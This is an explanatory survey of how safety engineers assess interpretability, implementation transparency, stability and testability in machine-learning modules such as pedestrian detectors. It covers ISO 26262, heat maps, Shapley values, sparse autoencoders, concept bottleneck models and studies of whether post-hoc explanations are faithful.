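# Interpretability, implementation transparency, stability and testability of machine-learning modules in safety-critical systems

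## Why do safety engineers ask for these four properties?

Safety engineers look for interpretability, implementation transparency, stability and testability in a machine-learning module (ML module) before they let it control something dangerous. An ML module consists of a component whose behaviour comes from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and the processing needed to run it. The most widely used ML modules for images and other sensor data are deep neural networks, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics among their uses. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage.

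The National Academies treat risk as a combination of a harm's frequency and severity, and count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level can be very low. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would average about one fatal accident in 25,000 years. Engineers achieved this rate with methods designed for hardware and programmed software, and they now have to apply the same methods to ML modules.

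A pedestrian detector illustrates the difficulty. A camera sits behind the windscreen of a car, an ML module finds the people in each image, and an ordinary program works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and applies the brakes. The module can miss a person, or report one who isn't there and make the car brake hard with a lorry close behind. US regulators want this function on new cars. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported a proposal to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, with tests that cover pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator, and published the complete safety argument for its ML module in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

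### What the safety argument has to contain

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for example when a detector works as designed but misses someone in a dark coat.

Under both standards, engineers start by listing hazards, which are conditions or events in a system that can lead to harm, such as following another vehicle too closely. They give each hazard an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous the development must be. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams working on cars combine the probability that the situation arises, the driver's chance of controlling it and the severity of the outcome to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Aviation has its own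 scale, the development assurance level (DAL).

The team also has to state the operating domain (called the "operational design domain" in standards), which is the set of conditions in which the module is supposed to work. For the pedestrian detector, it might be city streets in daylight, without snow, below 60 km/h. The safety argument doesn't cover other conditions, so another part of the system has to detect when the car leaves this domain.

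Development then follows the V model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, turning safety requirements into a software architecture, the architecture into unit designs, and the unit designs into code. At each step, someone checks the more detailed description against the previous one. Engineers then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the units together, then the whole software against the original requirements. This lets anyone trace a hazard to the line of code that addresses it, and back again. For example, in a conventional program that decides when to brake, a requirement sets the time to collision at which braking must start, a unit design expresses this as a comparison between two numbers, a line of code performs the comparison, and a test uses values on either side of the threshold.

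All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety cases can be long. The one for SMIRK's ML module rests on 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK has a deliberately tiny operating domain.

The underlying assumption is that if engineers develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls this the safety assurance principle. It relies on rigour and does not require direct measurement of an error rate. In practice, rigour means applying many methods, such as inspections, walkthroughs and coverage measurements, and most of these presuppose something about the software. A walkthrough, for example, needs software that a person can follow. With programmed software,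 engineers get such properties with little extra effort and seldom have to name them.

### How training takes the place of code

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers in the sums are called weights, and a large network can have hundreds of millions of them. In the pedestrian detector, the first list contains the brightness values of the pixels, and the last contains the positions of boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score.

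Nobody chooses the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method for detectors, people collect images and label them, here by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A training program then searches for weights $w$ that make the average error on those examples small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the network's boxes get further from the labelled ones. The program usually starts from random weights. It takes a handful of images, calculates for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then freeze the weights. The frozen network, still inside the training software, is the trained model. To run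 it in a car, engineers convert and compile it into a deployed program for the car's chip. Aviation guidance uses the name "inference model" for the deployed program.

People write code for the training program, the cost function and the arrangement of layers, but none of it refers to legs, coats or pushchairs. The same code could produce a traffic-cone detector if someone swapped the training images. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe the layers as closer to a generic execution platform, with training doing the actual implementation.

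This breaks the left arm of the V. "Detect pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They should then refine it into a specification that states what the module must do, including on inputs beyond the examples collected. Nobody knows how to write a complete one for pedestrians, because "pedestrian" is a human category that rules capture only partly. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications where possible (for instance, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so a taller detection is a false alarm). The training images can't supply the rest of the specification, because they are a finite sample with no guarantee of representing what the car will encounter, and dangerous cases tend to be rare.

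### The four properties

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. For the detector, an assessor would want to know whether a high score depends on the shape of a person or on something that appeared alongside people in the training images, such as a zebra crossing. An explanation is a piece of information about why the model gave an output or how it works.

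*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes implementation transparency as the ability to trace design requirements back from the implementation. For an ML module, each requirement must be traceable through the trained model to the deployed program, since the car runs only that program. Interpretability helps but isn't enough, because a developer might understand a small model completely and still have no record of which requirement each part serves or whether the compiled version matches the model.

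Terminology varies considerably between sources. Standards and regulators often write "explainability". In the SMIRK paper, Borg and colleagues use "interpretability" for a passive characteristic, how much sense a model makes to a human observer, and "explainability" for an active one, where the model itself clarifies its workings. "Transparency" is the word most likely to mislead. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2022) uses it to mean the extent to which a user can infer why a system made a decision, which is the same as interpretability and unrelated to tracing requirements.

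*Stability* covers two separate things, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines both in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Training stability concerns the process that makes the model. If the developers replace some of the training images, correct a few labels or start from different random weights, does training yield a module that behaves the same? Output stability concerns one finished model. If the input changes slightly, as it does when a camera sensor adds noise, does the output stay nearly where it was? EASA writes the second as a condition on the model $f$:

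$$\|x' - x\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x') - f(x)\| < \varepsilon$$

EASA's condition requires that any two inputs less than $\delta$ apart produce outputs less than $\varepsilon$ apart, where the engineer picks both limits. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 reads more strictly, because it defines stability as output that stays the same under specified disturbances of the input. A detector whose box shifts by one pixel when the image gets noisier could meet EASA's condition but fail a literal reading of the draft.

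Robustness, as distinct from stability, means acceptable behaviour under adverse conditions such as fog, rare cases, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attack, although many papers also use the word for output stability. EASA wants separate evidence for the stability of the learning algorithm, the stability of the trained model and its robustness in adverse conditions. One reason to keep them apart is that "robust" alone is too vague. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a claim of robustness needs to name the aspect of performance that should hold steady and the disturbances it should withstand.

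*Testability* is the degree to which testing would reveal any faults in the module, meaning defects that can produce wrong outputs. It depends partly on the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test output is right. The oracle for the braking threshold is arithmetic, but for the detector it is usually a person who labelled the image, and people disagree about how to label a half-hidden cyclist. Testers also need a coverage criterion, a rule for measuring how much of a program, a model or an operating domain the tests have exercised.

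The four properties are distinct from accuracy, the share of outputs that are right on some test set. A detector that never reports anybody satisfies the stability condition above for every choice of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, even though it misses every pedestrian. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the four properties either. Suppose a team trains the detector twice, and each version misses 100 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, for an accuracy of 99%. The first version's misses are scattered over various blurred images, but 80 of the second version's misses are people in wheelchairs. This difference matters a great deal for safety, and the team will find it only if somebody can understand the model or has a test set that separates out wheelchair users. If retraining can turn the first version into the second, the team can learn little about a retrained module from a safety assessment done before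 the retraining.

### How they entered safety engineering

The list comes largely from attempts to apply ISO 26262 to machine learning. In 2017, Salay and colleagues named four characteristics of ML that hinder safety assessment. Non-transparency (their word for lack of interpretability) makes it harder for an assessor to become confident that the model operates as intended. A residual error rate means that designers must assume the component will sometimes fail, and even the estimate of that rate carries only a statistical guarantee. Dependence on training data is a problem because the examples may be unrepresentative. Instability means that training on the same data can produce quite different sets of weights. The resulting models may behave alike but differ greatly in structure, which makes it difficult to debug a model or reuse parts of an earlier assessment.

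They also reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units, and about 40% of those 34 have no meaning for an ML component. For example, one rule forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no variable names in that sense. Other techniques can be adapted, including walkthroughs, though the lack of interpretability is an obstacle to walkthroughs.

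Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, sorted the same trouble into five gaps between ML and the automotive standards:

- Design specification: the model gets its target from examples, so what it has learned may differ from what the designers wanted.
- Implementation transparency: ISO 26262 requires a trail from requirements to design, and reviewers can't follow one through a very large number of weights.
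- Testing and verification: coverage rules written for program statements and branches don't carry over, and proving properties of large networks is computationally very hard.
- Performance and robustness: error rates in the real world can exceed those on the test set.
- Run-time monitoring: a run-time monitor is a separate function that watches the module in operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. Conventional monitors follow fixed rules, whereas a network can be wrong and report high confidence.

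The concerns changed somewhat between the two lists. The later list has separate entries for implementation transparency and testing, and treats interpretability mainly as a means of achieving traceability. It no longer includes training instability, which is also missing from the five gaps in the 2021 survey by Mohseni and colleagues. This looks more like an oversight than a considered judgement, since neither paper argues that retraining has become harmless.

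Two of the Waterloo authors had meanwhile tried to put numbers on the obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki took the 83 software methods they now counted in ISO 26262 and asked which ones an engineer could still use if something was missing. They scored verification and testing separately. Verification in this scheme means checking one design step against the previous one, by inspection, walkthrough, analysis of the code or formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a model meets a stated property for every input in a given set. Number the methods of one kind from 1 to $n$. At integrity level $a$ their score is

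$$S_a = \frac{c_1 r_{1,a} + c_2 r_{2,a} + \dots + c_n r_{n,a}}{r_{1,a} + r_{2,a} + \dots + r_{n,a}}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if method $i$ remains applicable under the given condition and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_{i,a}$ is how strongly the standard recommends that method at level $a$ (1 for "recommended", 2 for "highly recommended"). Suppose a level has three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and only the last remains applicable. The score is then 1/5, whereas an unweighted count would give 1/3. The published figures are averages over ASIL A to D, and the scores vary little between levels (the largest standard deviation is 0.03).

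| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification exists, model not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| No specification, model interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |

An opaque model rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, by weight, but almost none of the testing methods, since most tests treat the software as a box with inputs and outputs. A missing specification rules out about half of each kind, because engineers then have nothing to check a design against and no stated behaviour from which to derive tests. Nearly all the testing methods that remain without a specification also work on an opaque model. The remaining verification methods make up 0.50 of the total verification weight, and at least 0.24 depends on people being able to read the model, since only 0.26 can do without that. Salay and Czarnecki point out that someone walking through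 an interpretable pedestrian classifier could still spot bad logic without any specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

The scores measure whether a method can be applied, not whether it finds faults, so the 0.97 in particular is easy to misread. Testing with extreme input values counts as applicable because a tester can feed such values to a neural network. But extreme values catch bugs in programs because programmers tend to make mistakes at boundaries, and there is no obvious reason why a network's errors should cluster there. The weights of 1 and 2 are a convention, and the catalogue of methods reflects how people write conventional code.

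The table also has no row for a module that lacks both a full specification and an interpretable model, as a neural pedestrian detector normally does. Such a module's scores can't exceed the lower figure in each column, because a method that works with neither would also work with one of them. So at most 0.26 of the weighted verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods remain applicable.

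## How can anyone understand what a neural network has learned?

A team that wants an interpretable module can either build a model that a person can follow directly, or train whichever model performs best and explain it afterwards, which researchers call "post-hoc" explanation. A post-hoc explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong about the model because, unlike an interpretable model's explanation, it is not the calculation itself.

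Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some describe how the model treats any input, and others describe why it gave one particular output. An understandable account of the whole model also explains each output, because anyone can follow the calculation for that input. But a developer who has explained a thousand detections still can't be sure what the model will do with the next image.

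### Who needs which explanation

An explanation has to suit the time and expertise of the person who receives it, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean. They expect everyone involved to use explanations of single outputs, and everyone except the operator to also use explanations of the whole model.

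According to Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, developers mainly need to understand the whole model because they have to predict where it will fail and correct it. They also need explanations of single outputs in odd cases. Certifiers have similar needs, since approval covers inputs that nobody has tried. An operator, such as a pilot whose display reports another aircraft, needs a simple reason for that one report within seconds. The driver of a car that brakes by itself has even less time. An accident investigator starts with a single output, such as a detector's failure to identify a pedestrian, and can spend months on it, but then needs to understand the whole model to judge whether the same thing will happen again.

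Cima and colleagues also count the documented training data, together with the statistical argument that test performance will carry over to new images, as an explanation of the whole model, and a stronger one than people can give for their own complex decisions. This stretches the meaning of "explanation", because such an argument gives a certifier a reason to expect correct outputs but doesn't show how the model distinguishes a person from a post.

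### Why deep networks are hard to read

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, start with a model that is easy to understand. It predicts someone's salary by multiplying their age by one number and their years of schooling by another, then adding the results. Each number applies to one meaningful quantity, so a reader can see how much an extra year of schooling adds to the predicted salary.

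The owner of a deep network can print out every weight, but the first problem in understanding them is how many there are. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by current standards, has a layer with 384 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 256 weights, for a total of 884,736 weights. Displaying filters as pictures works for the first layer, where they act directly on the colours of the image, but Cima and colleagues found that this quickly stops making sense in later layers.

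The second problem is that a weight or unit rarely means anything by itself. A unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes, and its value for a given input is its activation. Networks can store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer with two units must record whether a patch of the image contains a leg, a wheel or a lamp post. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart, so that a leg sets the units to (1, 0), a wheel to (−0.5, 0.87) and a lamp post to (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can distinguish the three as long as they rarely appear in the same patch. But the first unit responds to all three features and the second to both wheels and lamp posts, so neither unit represents a single feature. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, name superposition as the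 source of "polysemantic" units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

So an engineer can't find the part of the network that represents pedestrians by checking units one at a time. With the methods below, engineers either use only the network's inputs and outputs or search for directions instead of units.

### Heat maps

The most common explanations of an image model are saliency maps, which colour each part of the image by its influence on the output. The simplest maps use gradients, as training does, but hold the weights fixed and vary the pixels. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how much the detector's score $f$ changes when pixel $x_i$ changes slightly. Pixels with large values appear bright on the map.

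The gradient describes only tiny changes. If a detector is already certain that it has found a person, its score may be nearly flat, and pixels that matter a lot can look unimportant. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline image $x'$, for example a black one, and fading in the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

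All the pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Another variant, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing how strongly some pattern occurs at each position. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values.

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. In occlusion, the tester slides a blank rectangle over the image and records how far the score falls. When Cima and colleagues did this with a picture of a helicopter, the network's probability was 0.91 with the rectangle in one position and 0.99 in another. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches, greys out many random combinations, records the network's output each time, and fits a small linear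 model to the results. The patches with the largest coefficients become the explanation. LIME's inventors used it on a classifier they had trained to tell dogs from wolves, and found that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background.

That is a real success, and a developer could respond by collecting photographs of wolves on grass. But a heat map shows only where the influential pixels are, not what the network does with them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a husky for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map would probably find it convincing. Some popular methods also fail basic tests of whether their maps reflect the trained network at all.

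### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP, a widely used set of tools, applies them to models by treating the input features as the players and the output as the payoff.

Take two features of a street image, the legs (A) and the head and shoulders (B) of a pedestrian. The tester measures the detector's score, in points above a baseline, with each combination visible:

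| Visible features | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| Legs only | 10 |
| Head and shoulders only | 20 |
| Both | 40 |

The legs add 10 points if they appear first and 40 − 20 = 20 points if they appear second, so their Shapley value is the average, 15. The head and shoulders add 20 points if they appear first and 40 − 10 = 30 if they appear second, so their Shapley value is 25. The two values sum to the full score of 40.

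Occlusion gives different figures for the same detector. Covering the legs lowers the score by 20 points, and covering the head and shoulders lowers it by 30. These drops total 50 points, more than the detector's score of 40, because the two features add 10 points more together than they do separately, and occlusion counts those 10 points twice. Shapley's method splits them equally between the two features.

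With $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the features could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a group that doesn't contain $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are visible. An image divided into 50 patches has $2^{50}$ possible combinations of visible patches, about 1.1 quadrillion, so tools estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

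Shapley values pose two difficulties for safety work. First, the tester has to decide what to put in place of a missing feature. Grey paint, blur and pixels from another photograph can all give different scores, and some of these images resemble nothing the network saw in training. Second, averaging hides the bonus. A detector that always gave 15 points for legs and 25 for head and shoulders would have the same Shapley values as the one in the table. But if a parked car hid everything except the legs, that detector would score 15 and the one in the table would score 10, which could decide whether the approaching car brakes.

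### Testing for concepts

A certifier may worry, for example, that the detector depends on zebra crossings. TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") can test for this. The tester runs images with and without zebra crossings through the network and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to it represents "zebra crossing". Finally, the tester takes images of pedestrians and calculates whether moving their activations slightly in that direction would raise the score. If it would for nearly all of them, the detector is sensitive to crossings.

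Network Dissection starts from images in which people have outlined objects, parts and textures, and measures how well each unit's activations match the outlines.

Both methods require someone to have thought of the concept first. A developer can search without naming a concept by generating an image that maximises a chosen output, or by finding the existing images that activate a unit most strongly. These searches can reveal connections that nobody would have listed. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a mast shaped rather like a traffic cone. They recommend these searches as sanity checks and warn that published examples tend to be the easiest to interpret.

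### Features and circuits inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the parts of a network that carry out meaningful steps of its calculation. Since about 2023, its main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that tries to undo superposition. It receives a list of activations $x$, turns it into a much longer list $z$ in which most entries should be zero, and then reconstructs the original:

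$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in $z$, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with a few features from a large dictionary. The features come without labels, so people name them afterwards by looking at which inputs activate them.

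*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with 768 numbers. The autoencoder turned these numbers into 8,192 possible features and retained 99.8% of the variation. For each of the strongest features, Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated it most. One feature responded mainly to the windows of business jets, another to the windows of airliners, and another to the struts between the wings of biplanes.

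Others were messier. One feature responded to the rear landing gear of the Dash 8, a regional airliner, but also to parts of its fuselage and the area around its engines. None of the feature's top 50 patches came from another aircraft, so "Dash 8" may be a better name for it than "landing gear".

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of language models and related systems, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. One common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. With a real network, nobody knows the right number of features per input or has a list of true features to check against.

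Researchers also trace circuits, meaning features in different layers and the influences between them, because a list of features alone doesn't explain how the network gets from an image to an answer. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate certain blocks of an 18-layer language model using sparse features. The researchers then replaced those blocks with the transcoder and drew graphs of how features affected one another on a given prompt. Chatzoudis and colleagues applied the technique to vision transformers, a common type of image network. Their transcoders typically reproduced 89 to 95% of the variation in the blocks' outputs. The fit was worst in the middle layers, and errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces several blocks in a row. Some arrangements preserved classification accuracy, particularly those that replaced only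 later layers. The graph describes the replacement, so it explains the original network only to the extent that both compute their outputs in the same way.

By late 2026, researchers routinely used these tools on language models, but with more modest aims than a few years earlier. *Field Guide*, an online timeline of the field, records that Google DeepMind's team moved in 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to a "pragmatic" approach that accepts partial understanding if it helps with a safety problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable for investigating worrying behaviour, but says that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern irrelevant matters such as syntax.

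Simpler methods sometimes outperform those that use autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling which language a model writes in. Adding the difference between the average activations for two languages scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. For a pedestrian detector, these tools are currently best suited to generating hypotheses that a developer can then test, and are far from providing a readable account of the whole model.

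### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining black-box models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. Her central argument is that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%.

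An explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may still get the reasons wrong. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could help the linear model match COMPAS's outputs even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

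She also rejects the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, had error rates similar to those of a three-rule model based on age, sex and number of past offences. A rule list of this kind comes from an algorithm that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified examples}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

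where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of them. Rudin had a similar experience in a project that predicted failures of New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, whereas being able to read the models led the team to errors in the data, and correcting these helped much more.

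Rudin's general reason for expecting such models to exist is the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one on the available data. If this set contains many quite different models, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. This conjecture is plausible but not guaranteed, and Rudin accepts that finding the simple model may be computationally hard. Having many different models in the set also means that a small change in the data can lead training to a very different one.

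She proposes two policies. The stronger would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Does the argument apply to images?

The obvious reply is that data from courts and power grids already have clear meanings. A rule can use "three past offences" but not the brightness of pixel 40,212. The worry is older than modern deep learning. MIRI's 2013 blog post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* already described the common view that many of the most powerful methods were among the least transparent. Cima and colleagues describe a few transparent designs but concentrate on explaining ordinary networks, because they assume, without testing it, that simpler transparent models couldn't reach the performance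 their applications need.

Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in vision and that rules about individual pixels would be useless. She proposes keeping the network but constraining how it computes its output. Her example is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. The explanation is part of the calculation, and Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the original black boxes. However, a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Cima and colleagues therefore accept that prototype networks offer some extra insight, but do not think a person could work through them step by step.

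Concept bottleneck models are the other main design. They first predict concepts that people can recognise, such as "curved beak", and then predict the class from those concepts. A person can check and correct these concepts. The same design could force a pedestrian detector to report a head, a torso and legs before it reported a person.

Researchers usually test concept bottleneck models on a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, where they do well. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained two popular versions, which identified the species correctly 73% and 77% of the time. They also trained ordinary classifiers using only the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best of these reached only 37.5%. The annotations are noisy, with one crowd worker per image, so 37.5% isn't a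 strict upper limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts. But the size of the gap suggests that the concept models got much of their accuracy from something else.

To find the source, Saralajew and colleagues built models that identified species from the concept scores alone, and limited how much of the image could affect each score. Accuracy was 72% when each score could use the whole image, 43% when it was limited to a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9. Most of the species information in the scores had evidently come from outside the relevant patch. For example, a "curved beak" score can rise because the rest of the bird looks like a species with a curved beak. Even the models limited to 33-pixel patches often used the head as evidence for the wings, body and tail, because the usual training labels give every bird of a species the same concepts.

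*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the same tension as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. Passing finely graded concept scores to the classifier raises accuracy but can also let unrelated information through. The paper instead proposes using written captions as the bottleneck and keeping the captioning stage and the classifier independent.

The present evidence supports the reply to Rudin more strongly for images than for court records, but not conclusively. In the bird experiments, making the concepts mean roughly what their names suggest lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, but some of this loss reflects poor annotations and the small patches, which also made the concept predictions less accurate. Detecting pedestrians may require fewer concepts than distinguishing 200 species of birds. But a car has to detect people who are distant, half-hidden or badly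 lit, and none of these experiments tested that. Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require manufacturers to publish the accuracy of their best interpretable detector, would help here because they would at least have to build one.

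## Can explanations serve as safety evidence?

Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector gives an assessor 500 heat maps, all bright on the people and dark elsewhere. Whether they count as evidence depends on the method that produced them. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the calculation the model performed, stable if near-identical inputs receive near-identical explanations, and useful if people who have it find more faults than people who don't. An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a program that traced the outlines of everything in the image would produce very stable maps, but they would not depend on the detector at all.

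### Do heat maps depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested faithfulness by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers. They worked back from the output layer by layer and redrew the heat maps at each step. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed a lot. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised.

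"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports a test on networks that had memorised more than 95% of their shuffled training labels. Such networks can only guess on new images. Yet for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to those in the original map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

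The case against guided backpropagation remains disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the test images. When an image contains several objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the right object for a trained network and gives a visibly different map for a random one. The detector's team should therefore run the checks on its own street images, using the versions that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted to detectors. Failing is a good reason to reject a method for that task, but passing is only weak evidence for the method, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still explain its output incorrectly.

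### Do similar images get similar explanations?

A faithful explanation can still be unstable. Suppose a detector's score is the larger of two numbers, one measuring how much part of the image looks like legs and the other how much part looks like a head. The inputs (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) both score 0.50, but the gradient is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second, so the explanation switches from legs alone to the head alone. Both gradients are correct, but an assessor who saw only the first image might conclude that the detector ignores heads.

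People can also exploit this kind of fragility. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues that manipulated the explanations from saliency methods. An assessor who receives a few well-chosen maps should therefore ask how much the maps change with slight noise and with a different baseline.

### Do explanations help people find unsuspected faults?

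Heat maps exposed the snow behind the wolves, which suggested they could catch other shortcuts too. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still work when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on all the images of children before puberty. They counted a model as flawed if, when the cue was added to images from other classes, it assigned more than 85% of them to the class that carried the cue in training. They counted it as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

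The researchers scored the similarity of heat maps on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They used four methods to make heat maps for tagged hand X-rays and compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for flawed models, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound models, which ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. On X-rays without a tag, the maps of flawed and sound models differed, but an engineer normally has no sound model for comparison, and there is no tag for the map to highlight. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

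Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained an ML model, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
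| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

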